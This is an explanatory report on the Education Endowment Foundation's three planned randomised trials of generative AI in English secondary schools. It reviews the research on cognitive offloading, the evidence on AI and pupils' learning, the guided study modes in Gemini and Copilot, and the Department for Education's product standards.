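# The Education Endowment Foundation's three trials of generative AI in schools

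## What the three trials are and how they came about

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) is a charity that funds tests of teaching approaches in English schools and publishes the results. On 27 November 2026 it launched three trials of generative AI, which is software such as Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or OpenAI's ChatGPT that produces text or other content on request. One trial covers maths homework, and another covers revision for science GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. In the third, pupils will learn biology with and without AI, and researchers will study how well the pupils judge when to leave a task to the software. The trials will run in spring and summer 2027, so there are no results yet.

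State-funded mainstream secondary schools in England may sign up, though eligibility rules differ by trial. Taking part is free. Schools need suitable computers and reliable internet. They must also help with the pupil assessments and surveys, and follow their usual safeguarding procedures. The EEF mentions other requirements but does not list them. If all three trials fill up, 134 schools will take part.

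The EEF says in *Who we are, and what we do* that it exists to break the link between family income and educational achievement, which is why everything it funds includes questions about disadvantaged pupils (those from low-income families). The Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, set it up in 2011 in partnership with the charity Impetus and with £125m from the Department for Education. The government endowed it again in 2022, with £137m according to EdCentral, which should keep it going until at least 2032. The EEF is therefore independent but funded largely by public money. By its own count in *14 new research projects to test approaches in schools*, 75% of state-funded schools in England have taken part in one of its projects.

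Two of the three trials involve Google's Gemini, and Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, is one of the EEF's smaller funders. It gave the EEF $2.4m (£1.8m) over three years, as the EEF announced in *Grant from Google.org to support the effective use of generative AI*. The money is for a tool that will guide teachers through research evidence, not for the trials.

### The three designs

| | Maths homework | Science revision | Deciding when to use AI |
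| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research team | Verian | Behavioural Insights Team | University of Leeds, with University College London and the National Centre for Social Research |
| Pupils | Year 9 (age 13–14) | Year 10 (age 14–15) | Year 9 (age 13–14) |
| Subject | Maths | GCSE science | Biology |
| What the team compares | Gemini's Guided Learning mode, over six weeks, with usual homework support | Guided mode, standard mode (Copilot or Gemini) and revision without AI | Learning with AI tools and learning without them |
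| Timing of the test | In class; interval after the six weeks not announced | One to two weeks after a revision session | Around three weeks later |
| Schools sought | Up to 51 | Up to 63 | Up to 20 |

A guided mode is a chatbot setting that leads the pupil through a problem with questions and small steps. In standard mode, the same chatbot usually just answers. Verian, a research company, will compare Gemini's guided mode with whatever help pupils get with their maths homework now. This can show whether guided Gemini works better than current practice, but not how much of any gain comes from the guidance and how much from having a chatbot at all. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government, includes both modes in its trial, so it can separate the two effects. The Leeds team has the smallest trial, and the only one that looks at pupils' own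 decisions about using AI.

### Performance and learning

A pupil using a chatbot can get every question on a worksheet right and still be unable to do any of them the next day. Researchers who test pupils only while they have the chatbot can't distinguish performance, which is what pupils get right with the tool, from learning, which is what they can still do later without it.

The gap between them shows up in the research so far. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed research relevant to American schools from kindergarten to age 18. AI tools clearly improved students' maths practice, programming projects and writing while the students had access to them, but the effects were mixed when researchers tested students without the tools. Of more than 800 papers, the reviewers judged that only 20 gave strong evidence of cause and effect.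 The November update of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52. Just five of the newly added studies of students took place in American schools, where the earlier review had found none, and the update still advises against generalising broadly from them.

The EEF thinks the most likely explanation for the gap is cognitive offloading, a psychological term for handing a mental task to a tool. In its call for research, *The impact of Generative AI (GenAI) on learning and cognition* (2026), the EEF defines it as delegating to an AI system thinking that the learner would otherwise do, such as recall, planning, reasoning, drafting, evaluation or problem solving.

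Under this definition, whether a pupil has offloaded work depends on what she would otherwise have done. A pupil who asks Gemini to solve an equation she could have solved herself has offloaded the work and lost some practice, but one who would have left the question blank has offloaded nothing and may have gained a worked example. The EEF wants to know whether handing over some tasks lets pupils acquire more knowledge than they would have without AI, and whether it leaves them over-reliant, under-challenged or quick to forget. It eventually hopes to tell teachers which kinds of thinking pupils should keep doing themselves.

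### How a randomised trial measures an effect

Comparing pupils who use a chatbot for homework with pupils who don't could not fully show whether the chatbot affected their scores, however much data researchers collected. Users might score higher because the chatbot taught them something, or because keen pupils with a laptop at home are more likely to use one. They might also score lower because struggling pupils turn to it most.

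In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign the participating pupils, classes or schools to groups, called "arms", and give every arm the same test. With enough participants, the arms start out similar on average in prior attainment, motivation and factors nobody measured. Any later difference in scores then comes from either the treatment or chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

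The EEF's *Evaluation glossary* covers the main rules for running a trial. Researchers should name their primary outcome, the one result that decides whether the approach worked, before the trial starts. Whoever marks the tests should not know which arm a pupil was in. Researchers should also analyse pupils in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even if they ignored the treatment, because pupils who drop out or don't comply tend to differ from those who persist. If half the pupils in the guided arm of the maths trial never open Gemini, for example, their scores will still count, so the result will measure the effect of offering guided homework help, which may be a lot smaller than the effect of using it.

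Pupils will know whether they have a chatbot, and people who know researchers are studying them may try harder. One remedy in the glossary is to give the comparison group a different treatment instead of nothing, so that both groups feel the attention. The science revision trial does something similar, since its guided and standard arms both get AI.

To report results, researchers use an effect size, which is the difference between two arms in units of how widely pupils' scores spread:

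effect size = (average score in the AI arm − average score in the comparison arm) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If the AI arm averages 31 marks out of 50, the comparison arm averages 29, and the standard deviation (SD) is 10 marks, the effect size is 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 58th.

The EEF translates effect sizes into "months of progress" because teachers rarely think in standard deviations. Its *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023) counts anything from −0.04 to 0.04 as zero months, 0.05 to 0.09 as one extra month, 0.10 to 0.18 as two and 0.19 to 0.26 as three, up to twelve months for an effect of about one SD. The pupils in the example would be three months ahead. In the EEF's list of its completed trials of educational technology and related approaches,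 headline results range from one month lost to three months gained, so an effect of 0.2 SD would be at the top of that range.

These conversions need care with short trials. The EEF explained in *The EEF view*, an article for the teachers' magazine Tes, that studies tend to find large effects when the test closely matches what pupils have just studied. Children who are taught a list of words will show a large effect on a test of those words and a smaller one on GCSE English. A trial built around a single revision session probably has to test the topic that pupils revised, because one session is unlikely to move a whole GCSE grade. If such a trial finds an effect of 0.2 SD, describing it as "three months of progress" in science would be misleading.

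### From a £2.5m fund to three trials

The EEF had already run randomised trials of AI for lesson planning with teachers, but no comparable trials with pupils. To fill this gap, it opened a fund of up to £2.5m on 8 June 2026, announced in *New landmark programme of research to investigate the impact of Generative AI*. In *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning*, an article for the education newspaper Schools Week, Kenney reported EEF chief executive Becky Francis as saying that the collection of robust evidence on AI's effect on learning "has barely begun – especially for learners under age 16".

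Part of the urgency came from how many pupils already use these tools. The EEF's announcements repeatedly say that 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds use AI to support their literacy and learning. The figure comes from the National Literacy Trust's *Young people's use of generative AI to support literacy in 2025* (2025), a survey of more than 60,000 teenagers at schools across the UK. The Trust counted 32,757 users of generative AI in that sample, which is nearer 55% of 60,000, so the 66.5% presumably rests on a smaller base, such as those who answered the question. It is hard to read a trend from the surveys because the Trust's figure for 2024, 77.1%, covered only teenagers who had heard of generative AI, according to The Bookseller's *Surge in young people's use of generative AI prompts concerns about literacy*. More than half of teenagers, and probably about two-thirds, used generative AI in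 2025. It is already part of how a typical Year 9 class does its work, and researchers can no longer count on finding pupils who have never used it.

The timetable was quick for research of this kind. Teams had until 30 June to express interest, and shortlisted teams had until 2 September to write full proposals. The EEF planned to tell the winners two weeks later and to put the projects before its grants committee in November. It scored full proposals mainly on the quality of the method (40%) and the team's experience (35%). It invited bids for up to four projects and has announced three. All three launched projects are randomised trials, although the EEF was also open to laboratory studies and designs without randomisation.

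The EEF wanted trials of general-purpose chatbots, so its call steered teams away from AI tutors and other products that companies build for schools. This way, the results would bear on tools most pupils use, such as Gemini or ChatGPT, rather than on a single tutoring product. The EEF tests specialised products elsewhere, mainly in the EdTech Testbed, a programme with the Department for Education that began in May 2026 and will include up to 100 quick evaluations and up to 15 large ones. The call did allow teams to test the "study modes" of general chatbots, which the EEF said could be promising and would still give generalisable results. Two of the three winning teams are testing these modes.

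The age range, 13 to 15, is a compromise. Most existing research is on university students. The EEF cites a review of 68 studies, 80% of which were in higher education. Undergraduates have chosen their subject and have had years of practice at studying alone, so what helps or harms them may not have the same effect on a 13-year-old. Younger pupils would be below the UK's age of digital consent, which is 13. Older pupils would be in Year 11, when they are preparing for their GCSEs and schools are reluctant to take part in long experiments.

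The EEF also insisted on a credible comparison group and warned that purely descriptive or correlational studies were unlikely to win funding. Such a group is hard to find because most teenagers already use AI. Pupils in a "usual homework" arm can use ChatGPT at home, and the more of them do so, the less the arms differ and the smaller any measured effect will be. The EEF raised this problem in the call and asked teams to consider what they could realistically control, both at home and in school.

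This is one reason the EEF also required every team to collect data on pupils' previous experience of AI. A pupil who has used chatbots daily for two years may have learned to get good explanations from them, or may have fallen into the habit of copying. Without a record of past use, a team could not tell whether a disappointing average result was due to the tool or to pupils' unfamiliarity with it. The EEF suggested, but did not require, that teams also analyse what pupils typed and what the AI replied.

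The EEF seems to be getting less evidence on longer-term effects than it asked for. It complained that most existing studies test pupils immediately after they have used a tool for a short time, so an early gain could hide a later loss, or the reverse. It therefore asked teams to address medium- to long-term impact, and said it would accept imperfect experimental control in return for a meaningful measure of lasting learning. The longest delay before testing it has announced for any of the three trials is about three weeks. That is respectable in a field where some experiments consist of a single 20-minute session, and it is long enough for pupils to forget a good deal, but it can't show much about the effects of a year of daily use. Teams may plan later follow-ups, but the EEF mentions none in its announcement.

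The EEF expects each team to write a study plan, have other researchers review it, and publish it on the EEF's website. A public plan commits the team to its main outcome and analysis, so that it doesn't measure a dozen outcomes and then build the report around whichever came out well. The EEF also asked for rapid reporting, because companies update their chatbots so often that a slow trial would describe software pupils no longer use. It expects the first findings in 2027.

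### What is still unpublished

As of early December 2026, neither the EEF nor the research teams seemed to have published a study plan or project page for any of the three trials. The teams presumably have fairly complete designs, since under the EEF's *Recruitment and Retention Guidance for Projects* (2026), recruitment starts after the grants committee has approved a project and a grant agreement has been signed. But the EEF has not published much of what a reader would need to judge the trials, including how it has divided the money, which AI tools the Leeds team will use, who will write the tests, and how the teams will keep AI away from the pupils who are supposed to work without it.

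The most important gap is the unit of randomisation. The EEF's call allowed teams to randomise whole schools, classes or individual pupils. Pupils in one school share teachers and a catchment area, so their scores tend to be correlated, and a trial that randomises 20 schools has only 20 independent units however many pupils sit the test. If the Leeds team instead randomises pupils within those 20 schools, it could have more than a thousand units and detect far smaller effects, but pupils in different arms might sit next to each other and share information.

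## The case that AI weakens pupils' learning

In September 2025 Tom Richmond, a former adviser at the Department for Education, warned of a "cognitive collapse" in schools. He feared that standards would fall because pupils and teachers who use AI would stop thinking hard about their work. He made the argument in *EducAItion, educAItion, educAItion*, a paper for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank. In recent guidance for schools, the department had told teachers to check AI output for accuracy and protect personal data. Richmond complained that the guidance gave too little attention to learning, as opposed to performance.

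He accepts that AI could play an important part in education. But he thinks younger and lower-attaining pupils are the most vulnerable to its effects, and he wants the government to review its advice (Tes, *AI risks harming pupils' ability to learn, research finds*, 2025). The department replied that its guidance already recommends caution with AI tools that pupils use themselves.

Ian Bauckham, who runs England's exams regulator, Ofqual, is most concerned about coursework that pupils write unsupervised. In *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), an opinion piece for Schools Week, he described how teachers of subjects such as A-level English and history now check essays for an unfamiliar style, a sudden jump in quality or unusual length. Better detection would make grades fairer, but it wouldn't help a pupil who has already traded "a short-term grade for a longer-term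 gap", because she hasn't practised building a long argument.

The fullest account of why AI would weaken learning is *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (2026), by Jason Lodge, an educational psychologist at the University of Queensland, and Leslie Loble, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney. They argue that pupils left to use AI as they like tend to hand over the thinking that would have taught them something. They are worried about novices using unrestricted chatbots, a group that includes most 14-year-olds doing homework. They don't believe AI is bad for learning in general, and they think good teaching and better-designed tools can prevent the harm.

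### Why effort matters

Lodge and Loble start from how memory works. People handle new information in working memory, which can hold only a few items at a time, perhaps four. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and learning means building organised knowledge there. An expert has far more stored knowledge to draw on than a beginner, but no more working memory.

Some kinds of practice build that store better than others. People remember a fact better if they recall it than if they reread it, which psychologists call the testing effect. They also remember an answer better if they produced it themselves, which is the generation effect. Lodge and Loble's example is a 2025 classroom study by Duplice, which did not involve AI. Some students came up with vocabulary words from a cue while others only reviewed them, and those who produced the words remembered them better in the long term.

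Recalling and producing answers is harder than reading them. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call this a desirable difficulty, meaning one that makes practice harder but leaves people with more lasting knowledge. Many difficulties do not have this benefit. A confusing worksheet wastes a pupil's attention, and a problem far beyond her may overload her working memory, so she learns little from struggling with it.

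For Lodge and Loble, whether offloading does harm depends on which part of the work the pupil hands over. A pupil who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in her history essay has more attention left for the evidence, but if she asks it to write the essay, she skips the recalling, analysing and organising that her teacher wanted her to do. Which tasks she can safely hand over varies from lesson to lesson, since correcting grammar may be the whole point of an English exercise. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no information about what the teacher wanted the pupil to practise.

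Pupils who use chatbots may not realise how little they have learned. Chatbots write clear, confident explanations, and people tend to mistake an explanation that is easy to follow for one they have learned. Lodge and Loble call this an illusion of competence and think it reinforces itself. In their view, a pupil who feels she has understood puts in less effort next time, a habit that some researchers call "metacognitive laziness". As a result, she knows less, relies on the chatbot more and gets worse at spotting its mistakes. *Why Johnny Can't Think* (2026), a paper on AI and cognitive engagement, says that work with these tools involves less "thinking by doing" and more "choosing from outputs". Choosing well takes knowledge, so Lodge and Loble reject the idea that pupils can skip learning facts and concentrate on critical thinking.

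### One homework question, with and without a chatbot

Suppose a Year 9 pupil has to solve 5x − 3 = 2x + 12.

Without a chatbot, she has to remember that she can do the same thing to both sides, and then decide what to do first. Say she tries to move the 2x across but adds it instead of subtracting it. She gets 7x = 15, so x is a little over 2. That looks odd, so she puts it back into the equation and finds that the left side comes to about 8 and the right side to about 16. She looks for the mistake, subtracts 2x this time, gets 3x = 15, and finds that x = 5. Both sides now equal 22. Over several minutes, she has recalled a rule, chosen a step, noticed an error and corrected it.

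A pupil photographs an algebra question, and a chatbot in its standard mode returns three lines of working that end in x = 5. Every line makes sense to her. She copies them out and gets full marks.

A week later, her teacher sets 4x + 7 = 9x − 8 in a test. The pupil who struggled has already practised deciding which term to move and what to do with its sign. The pupil who copied has only seen this done, and may be surprised that she can't start. Her teacher had no warning because her homework was perfect.

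She could also use the chatbot in ways that fall between these two cases. She could try the question first and ask the chatbot only to find her mistake, which would preserve most of the practice. She could ask for a worked example of a similar equation, or for five more to try. Lodge and Loble count requests like these as beneficial, but they claim that pupils in a hurry will mostly ask for the answer. That claim is about behaviour, so it has to be checked separately from the psychology of memory.

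### Early experiments on sunscreen and essays

The first well-known experiments used university students and chatbots that are now obsolete. In spring 2023, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictional friend on whether sunscreen containing nanoparticles was safe (*Cognitive ease at a cost*, 2024). They randomly assigned 44 to research the question with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 47 to use Google. After 20 minutes, everyone wrote a recommendation without notes.

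The ChatGPT users found the task easier. On a seven-point scale of how much effort they put into making sense of the material, they averaged 3.1, against 4.8 for the Google users. They also justified their advice less well, averaging 1.2 points out of 7 against 1.9, a large difference of about 0.7 SD. Stadler and colleagues had not known which group would justify its advice better, since easier research might have left students with more capacity to understand the issue. They had expected the ChatGPT users to give more uniform advice, but found no significant difference.

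This fits the argument, but the study is far from a test of school learning. The students were 22 on average, worked on a single task and were not tested again later. The two groups also read different material, so the Google users may have written better justifications because they found better information, rather than because they worked harder for it. GPT-3.5 was much weaker than the models pupils have now.

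In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and co-authors tried to account for differences in the material that AI and web search provide. Across seven experiments with 10,462 participants, they found support for the idea that people learn more shallowly from an AI summary than from web search, even when the core facts are the same. Some of that evidence is participants' own reports of how much they learned, and web search is only one of the things a pupil might do instead of asking a chatbot.

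*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) got far more attention because it measured brain activity. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18 to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no tools. Each person wrote three essays under the same condition while wearing a cap of electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Eighteen of the participants then wrote a fourth essay with the conditions swapped, so that ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

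The unaided writers showed the strongest connectivity, meaning coordinated activity between brain regions, and the ChatGPT users showed the weakest. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they wrote the fourth essay without it, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked unaided from the start. The researchers called the lingering effect "cognitive debt".

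Some educators have taken this as strong evidence. Rycroft-Smith, in *The emerging evidence around the cognitive costs of learners outsourcing thinking*, an article for England's Chartered College of Teaching, called it a "landmark study" that demonstrated a likely decline in learning skills. Kosmyna was more careful and said the experiment could not show whether regular chatbot use changes how people think in the long run, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* She also said more connectivity is not necessarily better, because it can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed.

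In January 2026, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues published a detailed critique, *Comment on Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculated that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. That is stricter than the usual 80%, but the study's 54 participants are still few for an analysis with up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the claim about lingering effects depends on just 18 people. Stanković and colleagues also found that Kosmyna and colleagues had reported one of the quoting results from the fourth session in opposite directions in different parts of the paper.

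Two of their other objections matter more for the argument about learning. The search engine users could quote their essays as well as the unaided writers could, which counts against the idea that relying on tools in general builds up a debt. Reciting a sentence is also a poor measure of whether someone understood the subject. People who let ChatGPT write their sentences will naturally struggle to repeat them, which is more or less the generation effect. A history teacher would want to know whether they could explain the causes of a war, and the researchers reported no test of that kind.

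I don't think the essay experiment should move anyone much in either direction.

### A larger experiment with GPT-5

The best recent experimental evidence supports the pessimists more directly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults, most of whom worked on fractions. In the first experiment, one group solved 12 problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each question and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. The comparison group did all 15 problems without help.

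People who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the comparison group solved 73% and skipped 11%. However, Liu and colleagues noticed a flaw in how they had selected participants. They had dropped anyone who got too few of the early problems right, and some weak participants could pass that filter only with the AI's help. This would have left the AI group with more people who were already bad at fractions.

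A second experiment fixed this by screening people with a short pretest before anyone had access to AI. Among the remaining 585 participants, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. The gap was still statistically significant but shrank from 0.42 SD to 0.19 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The smaller estimate is more reliable, and it is still notable for 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found an effect in the same direction.

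How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| What participants in the second experiment did | Share of AI group | Final problems solved without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use the AI | 12% | 89% |
| Comparison group, no AI offered | – | 77% |

This seems to be what Lodge and Loble would expect, but the participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who ignored it did much better than the comparison group, which had no AI either, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The pretest showed no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy questions and may have missed a difference. The answer-seekers could have done poorly partly because they were less able or less motivated from the start.

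The experiment also differs from school in ways that could make the effect there smaller or larger. The participants were adults brushing up on something they had once learned, and they were paid a flat fee and had no reason to care about the final questions. A pupil with an exam coming might use the AI more carefully, but she might also use it every evening for a year.

### Surveys of adults and pupils

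Richmond also relied on a survey of 666 people in *AI Tools in Society* (2025), by Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School. Gerlich found that frequent users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, and that this relationship could be explained statistically by cognitive offloading, which means leaving mental work to a tool. He also interviewed 50 people, either survey participants or people like them, about their dependence on AI.

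The survey compared heavier and lighter users of AI, so it can't show that AI weakened anyone's thinking, since people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more. The analysis of offloading has the same limitation because it uses answers from the same survey. It shows that AI use, offloading and weaker critical thinking go together, but not which came first. Some of the critical thinking measures were also self-assessments, as PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025) noted.

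Oxford University Press surveyed 2,000 pupils aged 13 to 18 across the UK in 2025, and 62% said AI had harmed their skills and development at school. A quarter agreed that AI makes it "too easy for me to find the answers" without doing the work, Adams (2025) reported in the Guardian article *Pupils concerned AI is harming ability to learn, research finds*. About one in eight said AI limited their creative thinking.

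But nine in ten pupils in the same survey said AI had helped them develop a skill (Tomescu, 2025, *Teaching the AI-native generation*), so at least half must have reported both a benefit and a harm. One 14-year-old boy said, "I now think faster than I used to" (Reece, 2025, *New OUP research quizzes the AI-Native Generation on use and attitudes*). The survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how these pupils would have developed without AI. Pupils may also misjudge how AI has affected them. If Lodge and Loble are right about the illusion of competence, pupils who rely on chatbots should overestimate what they have learned, and a survey of their opinions would understate the damage. Pupils who reported harm could equally be repeating their teachers' warnings.

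The publisher's follow-up casts doubt on how often pupils use AI to avoid doing the work. In Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork* (2026), which covers almost 4,000 teenagers, only 24% said they regularly sought out AI for homework. When researchers gave some pupils a simple writing exercise and the option of using AI, 72% declined it. Asked what helps them learn with AI, about four in ten chose tools that lead them to the answer with questions, and only one in five wanted the answer straight away. I would put limited weight on the 72%, because an easy exercise with researchers involved is not much like three pieces of homework due tomorrow. Still, it is evidence against assuming that every pupil with a chatbot will copy from it.

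### Does the harm last?

Lodge and Loble's argument is about durable learning, but most of the experiments above tested people within minutes. The best-known classroom evidence they cite is an experiment in Turkish high school maths, in which students did worse once they lost access to AI. There is less evidence on longer delays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper proposing a self-reflection tool for AI users, researchers analysed 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. They found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained. This evidence is more relevant to schools than a brain scan or a quick quiz, but the study compared results over time without random assignment, so other changes in how students worked could explain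 part of the decline.

Several reviews have found that AI improves learning on average. Lodge and Loble respond that the favourable studies tend to measure short-term performance with support, and they count studies that used a post-test or exam among these. The objection is fair when pupils still have the chatbot during the test, but much weaker when they don't. Anyone who discounts favourable results because the test came too soon has to discount Liu and colleagues' result for the same reason.

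The EEF's science revision trial will help settle this because it includes a delayed test. If the pessimists are right, pupils who revise with a chatbot in standard mode should do worse on that test than pupils who revise without AI, however well the revision session seemed to go. Guided mode should do less harm, because pupils still have to produce some of the answers. If the standard-mode pupils do just as well as those without AI, Lodge and Loble could still argue that one session is too short to create a habit of outsourcing, but not that the researchers had measured only performance.

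## The case that well-designed AI strengthens learning

Supporters of AI in schools argue that a chatbot can do much of what a good tutor does, even if pupils learn little from copying answers. They add that very few pupils have a tutor. A teacher who spent a whole one-hour lesson going from desk to desk in a class of 30 could give each pupil two minutes. In 2020, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average gain of 0.37 SD. But tutors cost money, and a pupil who gets stuck on her chemistry at eight in the evening may have nobody to ask.

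A chatbot can explain an idea a third time in different words, comment on a practice answer immediately, and write ten more questions. Offering this to one more pupil costs a school very little. Google includes Gemini free in every edition of Workspace for Education, its software package for schools, and Microsoft doesn't charge schools extra for the study features in Copilot. The government's plan for AI tutoring depends on the same argument. AI might also increase the supply of good human tutoring. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, when less experienced tutors used AI tools designed for education, they gave better support and their students learned more.

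This argument's strength is that it compares a chatbot with the help pupils actually have, and many of them would give up without Gemini.

The two camps are closer than headlines about "cognitive collapse" suggest. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded that generative AI can support learning if clear teaching principles guide its use, and that pupils who just hand tasks over to it perform better without really learning more. Lodge and Loble would agree. The two camps still dispute whether companies can build that guidance into a general-purpose chatbot, and whether teenagers will put up with it.

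### How offloading could help

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on working memory. Some of it comes from the idea a pupil is trying to learn, and some from everything around it, such as confusing instructions or fiddly arithmetic. If a tool takes over some of that surrounding work, the pupil has more attention left for the idea. People used tools to reduce cognitive load long before AI. In an example from Third Space Learning's *Cognitive Offloading And AI In Schools*, a child adding 38 and 29 writes down her working to ease the strain on her memory.

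Suppose a Year 10 pupil is revising how the length of a wire affects its electrical resistance. She has the voltages and currents from a class experiment and has to divide each voltage by the matching current to get the resistance.

| Length of wire | Voltage | Current | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 cm | 0.60 V | 0.40 A | 1.5 ohms |
| 40 cm | 0.75 V | 0.25 A | 3.0 ohms |
| 60 cm | 0.90 V | 0.20 A | 4.5 ohms |
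| 80 cm | 0.96 V | 0.16 A | 6.0 ohms |

The first three columns don't show much of a pattern. If she is shaky on decimals, she may have forgotten what she was looking for by the time she has worked out 0.96 ÷ 0.16. If a chatbot fills in the last column, she can see that every extra 20 cm adds 1.5 ohms, so doubling the length doubles the resistance, and she can predict 7.5 ohms for a one-metre wire. She can then try to explain the pattern by reasoning that electrons in a longer wire have more metal to get through and collide with more of its ions.

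She would lose most of the benefit if she asked the chatbot for the explanation too, or if her teacher had set the exercise to practise the resistance equation. A calculator could have done the divisions just as well. The chatbot is more useful afterwards, when it can respond to her explanation and point out, say, that she has described the pattern without giving a reason for it.

According to the Education Endowment Foundation, Ma and Zhong's 2025 meta-analysis of 34 studies found that generative AI significantly reduced learners' external cognitive load. But a lighter load doesn't guarantee more learning. The ChatGPT users in the sunscreen experiment also found their task easier, yet they justified their advice less well. Offloading helps only if pupils use the attention they save to think about the idea itself. Optimists expect that a well-designed tool can get pupils to do this, while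 pessimists expect pupils to just finish the task sooner.

### How guided modes work

Google launched its guided mode, Guided Learning, in August 2025. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) reports that the developers had found better prompting alone "wasn't enough to create a meaningful learning tool". They therefore developed LearnLM, a family of models with extra training for teaching, and built its abilities into Gemini. They then created the mode by adding system instructions, which are standing directions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* (Meares, 2025) says these instructions direct Gemini to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and to lead the user towards a homework answer instead of supplying it. Teachers, student testers and people who rated the quality of the teaching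 gave feedback.

Meares, a contributor to Google's blog, used the mode to learn Spanish. When Meares asked for help with verb conjugations, Gemini introduced the topic, proposed an order of study and checked whether Meares was ready to start with regular -ar verbs. It tested Meares after each explanation and ended each topic with a recap and suggestions for what to study next. Ghahramani (2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that 76% of the mode's messages in a trial in Sierra Leone contained guiding questions and only 2% gave direct solutions. However, teachers ran those lessons, and a pupil alone at home might push harder for the answer.

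The closest thing in Copilot is the Study and Learn Agent, which Microsoft built for learners aged 13 and over. Microsoft's training page for teachers, *Use the Study and Learn Agent*, suggests, as one demonstration, asking why the left ventricle of the heart has a thicker wall than the right. (The left side pumps blood around the whole body, and the right side only to the lungs.) From Microsoft's description, a session might go roughly like this. The agent first asks the pupil to explain what she already knows, perhaps about where each side of the heart sends blood. It then prompts her to pause and think about a comparison, such as which of the two journeys needs more pressure. If she replies that both sides pump equally hard, it addresses the misconception with another question or a diagram. Afterwards, she can test herself with flashcards, a quiz or fill-in-the-blank sentences.

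Microsoft justifies the pauses by citing "desirable difficulty", the same idea Lodge and Loble use to warn against chatbots. It also recommends fill-in-the-blank tasks because pupils have to recall a term instead of recognising it. So both companies have designed their guided modes around the psychology behind the pessimists' worries. Microsoft says much less than Google about how it gets the model to behave this way.

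### Leaving the mode, and who can use it

A pupil who gets tired of Guided Learning's questions can presumably open an ordinary chat instead. Guided Learning is a button under Gemini's text box, and Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps* explains how to turn it on, but not how to turn it off or whether a school can lock it. Some of Gemini's features also work on the web without signing in, according to Google's *What you need to sign in to Gemini Apps*, so a school's account settings may not stop her from getting direct answers at home.

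In schools, every new Copilot conversation opens in a guided mode, the Study and Learn Agent, unless an administrator changes the setting, according to Microsoft's *Study and Learn Agent overview*. A pupil can switch to standard Copilot for that conversation if her school allows it. Because many people never change a default, this setting probably keeps more pupils in the guided mode than an optional button would, though it won't stop a pupil in a hurry from switching.

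Google tries to keep pupils interested by making the mode likeable. Student testers said they would engage with a patient, friendly "study buddy", so Google gave it that persona and had it use emoji.

Gemini's age rules shouldn't exclude anyone from the EEF's trials, because pupils in Years 9 and 10 are at least 13. Google's help page sets a minimum age of 13, or the applicable age in the user's country, for both personal and school accounts. Neowin's *Google brings Gemini to all Workspace for Education subscribers* conflicts with this, reporting that Google had opened Gemini to school accounts of any age. A school's administrator must also switch Gemini on. Google says pupils in the UK can't use Gemini with a personal account that their parents supervise, so these pupils would need a school account to take part in the homework trial. Google also says that school accounts treat pupils as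 under 18 by default and restrict some features. When Google (2025) announced its study tools, it opened Guided Learning to Gemini users of all ages but limited quizzes, flashcards and study guides to adults.

Microsoft's minimum age is also 13. Microsoft's *Study and Learn* explains that Copilot Chat is off by default for school pupils, so an administrator has to enable it before they can use the agent.

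### What the government expects of AI products

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, last updated on 19 January 2026, sets out product safety standards, mainly for companies that supply AI to schools. In the section on cognitive development, the department accepts that AI could harm pupils' thinking and tries to prevent this through design.

The department says that, by default, a product should not give pupils final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should begin with hints or partial steps, ask the pupil to try a first step or explain what she understands, and show the full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, such as when a pupil is reviewing what she has already learned. If a pupil wants to switch from a coaching mode to one that gives solutions more freely, the product should make switching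 harder or require a teacher's approval.

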